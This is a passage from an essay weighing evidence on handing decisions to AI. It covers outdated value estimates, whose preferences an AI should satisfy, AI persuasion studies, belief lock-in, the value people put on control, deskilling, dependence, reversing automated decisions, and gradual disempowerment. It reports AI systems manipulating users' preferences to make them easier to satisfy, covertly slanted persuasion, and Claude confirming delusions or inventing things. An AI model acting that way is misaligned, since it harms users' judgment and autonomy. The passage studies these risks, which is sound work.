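A supporter of handover can fairly conclude that an AI doesn't have to follow values perfectly to follow them better than a legislature does. The ten-year lag assumed for the slow council in the worked calculation looks realistic, and on some questions too short. The record does support the claim that people outside human institutions can eventually change them, though the people affected may die before that happens.

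### How up to date the models are

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp also tested whether AI models can accurately estimate how values have changed. They asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to estimate how people in each country would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. When the researchers named the country but no year, the models' estimates were fairly close to the latest survey, with average errors between 0.15 and 0.24 units on a map where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre.

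Daryani and colleagues then looked for the survey wave that best matched each answer. On average, it was between 4.5 and 7 years older than the latest one. This probably overstates how outdated the models' answers were when the latest surveys took place. There was no later wave for an answer to match, so random errors could only make a model look out of date. But those surveys were already several years old by 2026.

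The models were worse at reproducing change. When given the year of each survey, they reproduced only 45% to 68% of the change in the ten countries whose values moved steadily. For the six countries whose values reversed direction, they reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. Telling a model the year of the latest survey did not make its estimate for that year more accurate, so a council could not bring an AI up to date just by telling it the date. The council could give the AI new surveys, but this study did not test that. Even an AI that describes people's values accurately may not act on them.

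In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could help a model keep up with changing human values. They trained two models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of the time, and compared the models' values using questions about morality. Another model then had to follow the stand-ins' values, predict them, or interact with the stand-ins, with each able to influence the other. One approach retrained this model on each century's preferences, and the other projected the trend forward and trained the model on the projection.

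With the more reliable of two training techniques, plain retraining was best at following, scoring 7.03 compared with 6.95 for a simple projection and 6.68 for a more elaborate one. More surprisingly, it was also best at predicting, by a small margin. The elaborate projection did best only when the model and the stand-ins influenced each other. With the other technique, it also did best at following and predicting.

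Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Nearly all the texts are in English, and the stand-ins reflect historical trends only weakly. The prediction score also counts closeness to later centuries as progress, so a model would score well for anticipating a change for the worse.

Gallup's figures on support for same-sex marriage show how projections can go wrong. In 2022, extending the trend of the previous 26 years would have given a forecast of about 78% support by 2026. Assuming no change would have given 71%, which was still too high but much closer to the actual 65%.

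### Whose judgment should count

Even with information about how people's preferences have changed, an AI still needs a rule for which ones to satisfy, especially if it can change them itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalizes this problem. At each step, the world has a state and the person has a *cognitive state*, which includes every belief, taste and emotion that affects their judgment. The AI's action can change both. Each cognitive state has its own *reward function*, which scores the AI's actions, so the same action can score well by a person's present judgment and badly by their earlier one.

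In one example, an AI decides whether to show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Bob scores the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later showing 100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. If the AI adds up Bob's judgments as he makes them, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it should convert him. If it instead applies his final judgment to all three showings, they total 300.

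Going by Bob's initial judgment protects him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would tell the AI to keep him one, and to convert him back if he ever lost interest. The paper compares eight rules in all, and each has a weakness:

| Whose judgment counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The AI converts him | The AI gains by making people easier to please. |
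| Bob's at the end | The AI converts him | His earlier objections count for nothing. |
| Bob's at the start | The AI leaves him alone | The AI holds him to views he might outgrow. |
| Bob's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | The AI cannot help him do better than that. |
| Bob's at each moment, if the AI leaves his development unchanged | The AI leaves him alone | This also rules out teaching and therapy. |
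| Bob's now, looking one step ahead | The AI leaves him alone | Tricks with a quick payoff, such as clickbait, still score well. |
| Bob's in a state chosen as the right one | It depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose for him. |
| Every possible Bob's, compared with having no AI | The AI leaves him alone | The AI may never be allowed to do anything. |

The cautious rules look good in the table because Bob's conversion is plainly bad for him. But the same numbers can also represent a welcome change. Bob might hate his first week of exercise and love every week after it. A rule that stops the AI from turning him into a conspiracy theorist would also stop it from getting him to exercise, so the AI needs something other than these numbers to distinguish the two cases.

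The town's AI has the same difficulty. Realigning it every four years gave good results in the worked calculation, but the calculation assumed that the residents' new preferences were their own. Retraining may not help people whom the AI has already influenced, since they may ask for more of the same, as the converted Bob would. The paper also proves, for a simple class of cases, that an AI maximising people's satisfaction at each moment will influence them if doing so makes them easier to satisfy and it plans far enough ahead. An AI with authority for decades would have reason to plan very far ahead.

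These toy examples make the problem easier than it is by assuming that the AI already knows what every version of a person wants. But the results don't show that acceptable help is impossible. People help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no agreed rule for doing so, and an AI might learn to do the same.

### How far AI can move opinion

Experiments have shown that AI can change people's opinions, sometimes without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and afterwards their opinions had shifted towards that side.

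Conversations with AI can have large effects on political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The most advanced models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and techniques that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

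*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. After coaching, the debaters matched the AI only when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also changed behaviour, raising the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 points.

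Chatbots may be able to change people's moral judgments too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young people rated how wrong certain acts were on a nine-point scale and then discussed them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Strict arguments raised the average rating from 3.2 to 4.4, lenient ones lowered it from 7.5 to 7.1, and both effects lasted at least two weeks. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out as the explanation. The sample is too small to settle how strong the effect is.

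In most of these studies, people had agreed to discuss the subject on which the AI meant to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbots argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would move 1% and 21% of the electorate respectively.

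The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It never raised the subject with 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Even if the whole effect fell on the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations. This is good evidence that a slanted everyday assistant is much less persuasive than the earlier experiments suggest, at least on one subject over eight weeks.

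This evidence is less reassuring about an AI that runs a town, because residents would have to discuss the budget with the same AI that wanted them to accept it. The AI could also influence them without talking to them, as in the example of the closed swimming pool. No experiment has tested that kind of influence.

### When people and models learn from each other

People and an AI can also reinforce each other's beliefs without new evidence. Suppose a resident tells the town's AI that a bridge is probably safe. The AI combines this with what others have said and announces that the bridge is probably safe. The resident takes the announcement as independent confirmation, becomes more confident, and tells the AI so, although nobody has inspected the bridge again.

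Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this process with *N* − 1 people who consult one AI. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of *a*, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of *b*. If (*N* − 1)*ab* is greater than 1, the group becomes more and more confident in a false answer. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. The result holds only if people don't realise that the AI is repeating their own views back to them, and if nothing else, such as an engineer inspecting the bridge, corrects the error.

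They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions from an online debating forum. All of them consulted an authority without knowing that it got its views from the group. On each of four topics, their opinions started far apart and ended up close together, near one extreme.

Evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT's models over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. But when they followed the most active users individually, the drop was statistically significant on only two of six measures. People may also have changed what they used the chatbot for, rather than what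 they believed.

Using several AIs might not restore much variety. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that six models shifted people's views in very similar ways, with no significant overall difference between them on any of 12 topics. Public deliberation among people had reduced partisan polarisation, but the study found no sign that talking with the models did.

Users may not notice when an AI is holding them back. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people rely on an assistant as long as its values match theirs. After a sudden change in circumstances, the values of both can be badly out of date but still match, so the person keeps using the assistant.

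### How fast alignment would decay

In the same model, if a person's values move steadily, the gap between the person and an AI that keeps learning settles at the speed of the change divided by the AI's learning rate. An AI that closed a fifth of the remaining gap each year would stay about five years behind. It would have misjudged public support for same-sex marriage between 1996 and 2022 by 8 or 9 percentage points, and public opinion on abortion between 1975 and 2019 by less than one.

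An AI that stopped learning in 1996 would have sided with the minority on same-sex marriage by 2011, and by 2022 its estimate of public support would have been 44 points too low. On abortion, the same AI would have stayed reasonably accurate for more than twenty years. So an AI's knowledge of human values doesn't go out of date at a single rate, even within one country.

For driving, decay should be very slow, because people will keep wanting safe cars. A forecast of tax receipts can be wrong because the economy changes, but not because residents' values change.

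The cancer patient's priorities could change in a week, after a bad night or a conversation with her daughter. Surveys of how a population's values change are of little use here, but the AI can ask her again.

Budgets fall in between. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien found in "The Public as Thermostat" (1995) that Americans' support for more spending falls after spending rises. An instruction to spend more on roads could therefore be out of date within a few years because the roads had improved, even if residents valued roads as much as ever. An AI that consulted residents every year would avoid most of this error, and their underlying priorities would probably last through a mandate of several years.

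Decay would be fastest, and hardest to predict, for questions such as who may marry, whom the law protects and what a society is for. Views on these can stay the same for 40 years and then shift within five, or reverse after 25 years of steady movement. An AI's own influence could also do most to hide the decay on these questions.

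## Evidence on how much people value deciding for themselves

The worked calculation used an invented value for deciding for ourselves, either 3 or 8 a year. The real value is hard to measure, because someone may keep a decision only because they expect to decide better. A councillor who won't let an AI set the budget might value governing, or might think the AI will get the budget wrong. To tell these motives apart, an experiment has to establish what results a person expects from each option, then test whether they keep control even when it leaves them worse off.

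### Paying to stay in charge

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value deciding for themselves by studying pairs who shared a project. The principal started with the right to decide and could pass it to the agent. Whoever decided picked one of two versions of the project, on which their interests differed, and chose how much effort to put in. More effort raised the chance of success but cost the decider money. Both recorded their choices before they knew who would decide.

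The principal named the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide. If the agent had chosen at least that much, the agent decided, and otherwise she did. At exactly that level, she must have found delegating and deciding herself about equally good. Her guess about how hard the agent would work made no difference, because she gave up the decision only if the agent had chosen enough effort.

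In the second part, principals saw both options as plain gambles, with no reminder of where they came from, and said what certain payment would be as good as each one. Suppose, ignoring the cost of effort, that a principal has a 60% chance of winning 100 points if she decides, and that she lets the agent decide only if that gives her at least a 70% chance. If she later values the two gambles at 60 and 70 points, she has treated 60 points with control as equal to 70 without it, so control itself is worth 10 points to her. Her attitude to risk cannot explain the gap, because it also affects how she values the gambles.

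Across ten versions of the game, principals priced the gambles without control 16.7% higher on average than those with control, the same gap as in this example. Most principals put a positive value on control. Bartling and colleagues also found that this value rose with the stakes and was higher when the two people's interests were more closely aligned. If the same holds for machines, aligning an AI better would not by itself make people more willing to let it decide for them.

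*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) tested whether people prefer to bet on themselves. Participants estimated the chance that they would answer each of their own quiz questions correctly, and the chance that a partner would answer each of theirs. They then chose whether a payment would depend on their own answer to one question or their partner's answer to another. If participants had cared only about money, their estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from these bets. Overconfidence cannot explain the difference, because the 56.4% figure is based on participants' own estimates, which would already reflect any overconfidence.

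Participants varied a lot around this average. In a 2012 version of the paper, Owens and colleagues report that the most common premium was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and some preferred to depend on their partner. Giving participants more information about their partner's ability made little difference, so those who preferred to rely on themselves were probably not just avoiding uncertainty about their partner.

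These premiums are modest. The AI that gets 90 bridges right when the town engineer gets 70 does 29% better, which is more than the average participant in either experiment would have given up to stay in charge. On these figures, most people would hand a decision to a much better AI but not to a slightly better one. But the experiments used small sums and human partners, and people may feel differently when the alternative is a machine or the decision is about their own cancer treatment.

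### When the other party is a machine

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term *algorithm aversion*. Their participants could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even though it forecast better than people did, because they quickly lost confidence in it after seeing it make mistakes. In a follow-up, participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference.

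The first finding is mainly about trust, and people do not always distrust algorithms. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The second finding is better evidence that people value having a part in the decision, since a tiny adjustment can do little for accuracy. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want to be an author of the result.

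More recent experiments let people choose how much to delegate. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each group played one game with an AI adviser that proposed moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that made moves the player could not veto. Players could play any turn without the AI. Asked which they would want next time, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them.

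But only the delegate seems to have helped. Groups with the delegate achieved about 62% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 54% for groups without AI in an earlier experiment. The adviser made almost no difference, partly because players changed or ignored its proposals. The delegate's advantage may be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after correcting for the three comparisons (p = 0.10).

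The instructions deliberately left out that the AI traded better than people, so the players' preference for an adviser over a delegate doesn't show that they would accept worse results to keep control. That preference is sensible when nobody has told you how good either of them is. One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control", which sounds like valuing control. Another rejected all three because "I can make better decisions on my own", which is a prediction about results.

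*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) comes closer to holding results fixed. All else equal, its 116 participants preferred an AI partner whose behaviour they could adjust over one with hidden settings. They also judged the adjustable partner more predictable and more effective, so they may have liked control partly because they thought it improved teamwork. None of these experiments measured the value of control over an AI as carefully as Bartling and colleagues measured the value of control over a person.

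### Which tasks people want to keep

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) asked Americans how much AI involvement they would want in 100 tasks. The average answer did not favor full automation for any task. People most often preferred to have a person lead and an AI assist. Only about five people rated each task in each of the survey's two versions, and they disagreed considerably, especially about cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. Trust in the AI predicted their answers best. Whether they found a task fun or meaningful had no statistically significant effect.

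Workers in a much larger survey were keener on automation. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 Americans in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. For 46% of the tasks, workers on average liked the idea of an AI doing them, even after considering job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was freeing up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, though the link was fairly weak (a correlation of −0.28). In arts, design and media, they favoured automating only 17% of tasks.

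Shao and colleagues also report that for nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. But the researchers asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answered "a lot" may have wanted to stay involved or may only have doubted that the AI could do the task alone.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to private life. It asked 289 Americans who had used AI how much of various tasks they would want it to do, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average answer was 2.4 for travel, 2.1 for personal finance, just under 2 for physical health and 1.5 for mental health. With other factors held equal, people wanted 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust in the AI, and only 0.08 points less for each extra point of worry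 that life would become less exciting or fulfilling.

The survey can't show whether people want to keep tasks because they distrust AI, or distrust AI because they want to keep the tasks. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that distrust is the main reason people keep tasks, and if so, they would probably hand over more as AI improves. But someone who wants to go on planning the family holiday may find reasons to distrust an AI that could do it.

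Wheeler and colleagues conclude from participants' written comments that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep a role or the final say. One participant wanted the AI to find an appointment but ask before confirming it. Two thirds of the comments asked for help or collaboration, but only 9% explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. The survey is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that people want to delegate tasks but keep authority.

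Polls about medicine and government mostly don't show why people answer as they do. In a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. But only 38% expected this to improve patients' health, so many of those who were uncomfortable may simply have doubted the results. In 2021, Spain's IE University asked people in 11 countries about giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. In Europe 51% were in favour, as were most people in China, but most Americans were opposed. The European result might mean that many people care little about being governed by humans, or that they have a low opinion of their politicians. Both polls are also older than the AI systems people use now.

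### The pull of the familiar

People may also keep making a decision themselves because they always have. Surveys about Robert Nozick's experience machine show how easily this habit can be mistaken for a deeper value. Nozick expected people to refuse a lifetime of simulated pleasure because they care about reality. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave 79 students this choice, and 66 chose reality.

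If they chose it because reality matters to them, people who were already in the machine should want to leave. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation and that they could unplug. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13% chose reality. But this figure comes from a version in which unplugging meant waking up in a maximum-security prison, and only 24 students answered it. Few people would choose prison however much they valued reality. Other versions are fairer:

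| Choice | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Enter the machine, or stay in reality (Weijers) | 84% |
| Stay in the machine, or leave for an unfamiliar real life (De Brigard) | 41% |
| The same choice, with more emphasis on starting again (Basil Smith) | 29% |
| The machine or reality for a stranger who has spent half his time in each (Weijers) | 45% |

Support for reality was about 40 percentage points lower in the last version, which was designed to remove the effect of attachment to the familiar, than in Nozick's. Only about 12 of those points came from balancing the stranger's past. Another 12 came from choosing for somebody else, and 16 from removing distractions from the story. Attachment to the familiar therefore explains some but far from all of the refusals, and almost half of the students still chose reality for the stranger even though it meant a less enjoyable life.

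*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that people may refuse the experience machine because they dislike risk. Some also distrust the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the people who refused in Weijers's research had ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers may have such biases too, since *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence against the claim that they are immune.

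A similar reversal can test attitudes to automation. Traffic lights replaced police officers at most busy junctions long ago, and hardly anyone wants the officers back. If the commuter had grown up with self-driving cars, she might be as reluctant to take the wheel as she is now to give it up. The test is harder to apply to a town budget because no town has lived under an AI government for a generation. If one ever does, its residents will probably want to keep AI government, but that will prove no more than people's reluctance to try it does today.

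### Why a price does not settle the matter

People who would pay to keep making a decision may not value control itself. Suppose the residents of a town would each pay £50 a year to go on setting their own budget instead of leaving it to an AI. They might distrust the AI, be used to council meetings, or enjoy debate. If so, a better AI, a few years to get used to the change, or a debating club might satisfy them.

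The experiments on control rule out some of these explanations. Distrust of the agent's effort can't explain the premium that Bartling and colleagues found, because principals set their own minimum. Habit might explain part of it, since the principals started with the right to decide and people often dislike giving up what they have. Habit is less likely to explain the quiz results, since nobody started with either bet, but enjoyment is more likely to, because it is fun to win by answering correctly yourself. Wanting to decide may also differ from not wanting anyone else to decide. *Don't patronize me!* cites an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people preferred that others not affect their payoffs. An AI that left people alone might satisfy that preference, but an AI government would not.

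Even if people value control for its own sake, control might not be good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about reality, and argues that the inference works better as an appeal to the best explanation: if many people care about something for its own sake, perhaps the best explanation is that it really is valuable. Bartling and colleagues mention Adam Smith's argument from the 1760s that a democracy of slave owners would never abolish slavery, because people love to dominate others. If Smith was right, slave owners valued their control for its own sake and would have paid a great deal to keep it, but that doesn't show it was good. A principal who decides for an agent also has power over another person, so the premium could partly reflect a love of domination. The quiz avoids this problem because participants controlled only their own winnings.

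Being unwilling to pay for a say in a decision also doesn't show that having one is worthless. Before the First World War, some British women campaigned against giving women the vote. They would presumably have paid nothing for a vote, but it could still have been worth something to them. A patient with no savings may be unable to pay for a say in her treatment, and residents who have never governed themselves may not know how much they would value it. Someone who thinks self-government is good in itself can therefore accept that the most common premium in the quiz experiment was zero. But if they dismiss that result because prices are a poor guide to value, they can't also cite the 16.7% as proof of their view.

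## Evidence on whether control can be taken back

People who are unsure how much they value deciding for themselves could try letting an AI decide, as long as they can stop. Suppose a town council has let an AI run its budget for ten years and now wants the job back. It may have lost the *skill*, because nobody on staff remembers how to write a budget. It may have become *dependent*, because payroll, contracts and tax bills run through the AI, and nobody would get paid if the council switched it off. Or it may have lost its *bargaining power*, because whoever controls the AI no longer needs the residents' work, money or votes.

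None of these alone makes a delegation permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end human control, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. By that definition, a council that needs two years to train new staff has lost influence only for those two years.

### Lost skill

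The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced it. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, when they used AI for some patients and not others, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 they did without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

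The study is observational, so it cannot show that AI caused the doctors' detection rate to fall by a fifth in three months, though such a loss would be alarming. Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, though the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect the detection rate. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so there is no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths.

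A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate was 36.3% after they stopped, but this was no real improvement on their starting rate once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

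Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and may have got used to waiting for it to point things out, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, people who take a task back might recover their skill. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. Their margin of error also includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

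*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a third study, which followed 53 doctors in Japan for three years. When they worked without AI, those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others did not change significantly. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

One expert whom the Science Media Centre asked about the Polish study imagined the response "who cares if more cancer is identified". In the 44 randomised trials that Margaret Zhou cites, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%. If this share rises by 8 percentage points with AI and falls by 6 when the AI is switched off, a clinic that uses AI for more than about 43% of its patients will find adenomas in more patients overall than if it had never used AI. So even if the Polish result is right,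 it is a weak objection to using AI. It is a better reason to worry about stopping, because a clinic that switched its AI off would find fewer adenomas than it did before it had AI, at least for a while.

People can also lose skills without losing control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of sailors who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgment. The council can safely forget how to add up columns of figures as long as it can still tell a good budget from a bad one.

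### Dependence

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model rated each conversation for its potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

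The rates were much higher when people asked about their own lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software. Some users asked Claude to write all their messages to a romantic partner and sent them almost unchanged. A few came back to say they regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

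Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. If people like the conversations that weaken their judgment, they are unlikely to switch to an assistant that protects it, and a company that trains its models on users' approval may make the problem worse. Moderate and severe cases became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The people who send feedback may have changed over that time.

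The study measured potential harm in single conversations, so it can't show whether people could stop relying on Claude. Someone who asks for help with every message might write good ones if Claude were unavailable for a week. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by more than 100 experts, reviews the wider evidence on autonomy and finds early signs that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people trust its answers too readily. One of its examples is the Polish colonoscopy study, so the report is not entirely separate evidence.

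Organisations may find it harder to stop using AI than individuals do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI just to keep up. Eventually, essential services could not do without it, just as a country today cannot switch off its power grid. The comparison is apt, but governments still regulate the grid, set its prices and replace the companies that run it badly. A town that depends on AI can likewise stop using a particular system, if another supplier can take over and the council holds copies of its own records.

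### Two governments that changed course

Governments have withdrawn automated decisions, sometimes within days. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its exams, and schools estimated the grade each student would have got. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm to adjust the estimates, partly by each school's past results. On 13 August students received their A-level grades, which decide university places, and learned that the algorithm had lowered about 39% of their teachers' estimates. On 17 August, after protests, the government let every student keep the teacher's grade if it was higher.

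The reversal took four days because the teachers' estimates were already on file and could replace the algorithm's grades. The harm also reached many families on the same morning, and each could compare the algorithm's grade with the teacher's estimate. Scotland had abandoned a similar system six days earlier, after using it for a week. The change still came too late for universities that had already given places away.

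Australia took more than four years to abandon the scheme now known as Robodebt. The scheme, which began in 2015, spread people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights to identify those who had been overpaid benefits. If a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits in the second, the calculation treated him as earning A$1,000 a fortnight all year. He therefore appeared to have been working while he claimed, and he had to prove that he hadn't, often with payslips from years before.

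From 2017, a tribunal ruled in individual cases that such averages did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no court made a ruling that would have applied to everyone. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought with help from legal aid. The next year it agreed to refund about A$721 million.

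The Australian scheme was no harder to switch off than the English one, but its victims received their letters one at a time, many assumed the mistake was theirs, and the government was counting on the money. The scheme ended because Amato had a free lawyer and the department did not control the court. In both countries, people reversed the decision through institutions that the algorithm did not help run. If the AI that sets a town's budget also hears complaints about the budget, residents lose this way of reversing its decisions.

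### Lost bargaining power

Kulveit and colleagues worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that courts and elections may protect people only while governments and companies need people's cooperation. Their argument doesn't assume that any AI tries to seize power.

The argument begins with the economy. Employers pay people because they need their work, people spend their wages on what they want, and companies that ignore those wants go bankrupt. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, wages become a smaller share of income. A builder whose best customers want data centres will build them even while families are short of homes. Companies also hand more decisions to AI, because they lose business to faster competitors if they wait for a person to decide.

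Culture has so far needed human minds to carry its ideas, so a practice that ruined everyone who took it up tended to die out. AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas, so ideas could spread without doing people any good. People might also spend more time with AI companions and less with one another, and come to see it as normal that AI runs things.

Citizens can also resist the state, for example by striking, because it needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Such resistance would become ineffective if the government could tax AI companies instead and have machines do the work.

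People normally use one of these three systems to repair another, for instance by voting for regulation when companies behave badly. But companies can spend their wealth on lobbying, and a culture that admires AI may not demand regulation. If all three systems weaken together, people have no way left to correct any of them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the first link, arguing that even if people earn no wages, some will still own shares and land and have AIs invest for them, so human owners would still direct the economy. On this view, the argument is convincing only when it relies on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining power over the rest. This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but people who own nothing would have as little influence under a few rich owners as under machines.

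Ownership also has to give owners real control. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. Future shareholders might own companies in the same nominal way. The history of kings also gives some hope, because they noticed when they were losing their powers. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was executed after he lost.

Another objection is that people can vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that the main protection against this kind of disempowerment is political, because people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. They probably will at first, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would keep influencing a state that no longer needs the voters, and pointing to the right to vote does not answer that doubt.

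*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving everyone a personal AI to look after their interests would help a little, but that people would still share the world with companies and states. Suppose, for illustration, that people now have 60% of the influence, companies 20% and states 20%. If AI made each of them five times as effective, the shares would stay the same. But if it made people only twice as effective, while companies and states gained fivefold, people would lose their majority and fall to 37.5%, even though they could do more than before.

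Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, but people usually organise against changes that threaten them, and trends then split, stop or reverse. This is the best reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth. It doesn't show that the opposition would win, since strikes, for example, only put pressure on employers who still need the workers.

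Nobody has tested the whole argument, but research on oil-rich countries partly tests the claim about the state, because governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those that depended more on oil were less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study that followed countries over longer periods and found no such effect. Even oil states need soldiers and officials, so neither result settles what would happen to a state that did not need people at all.

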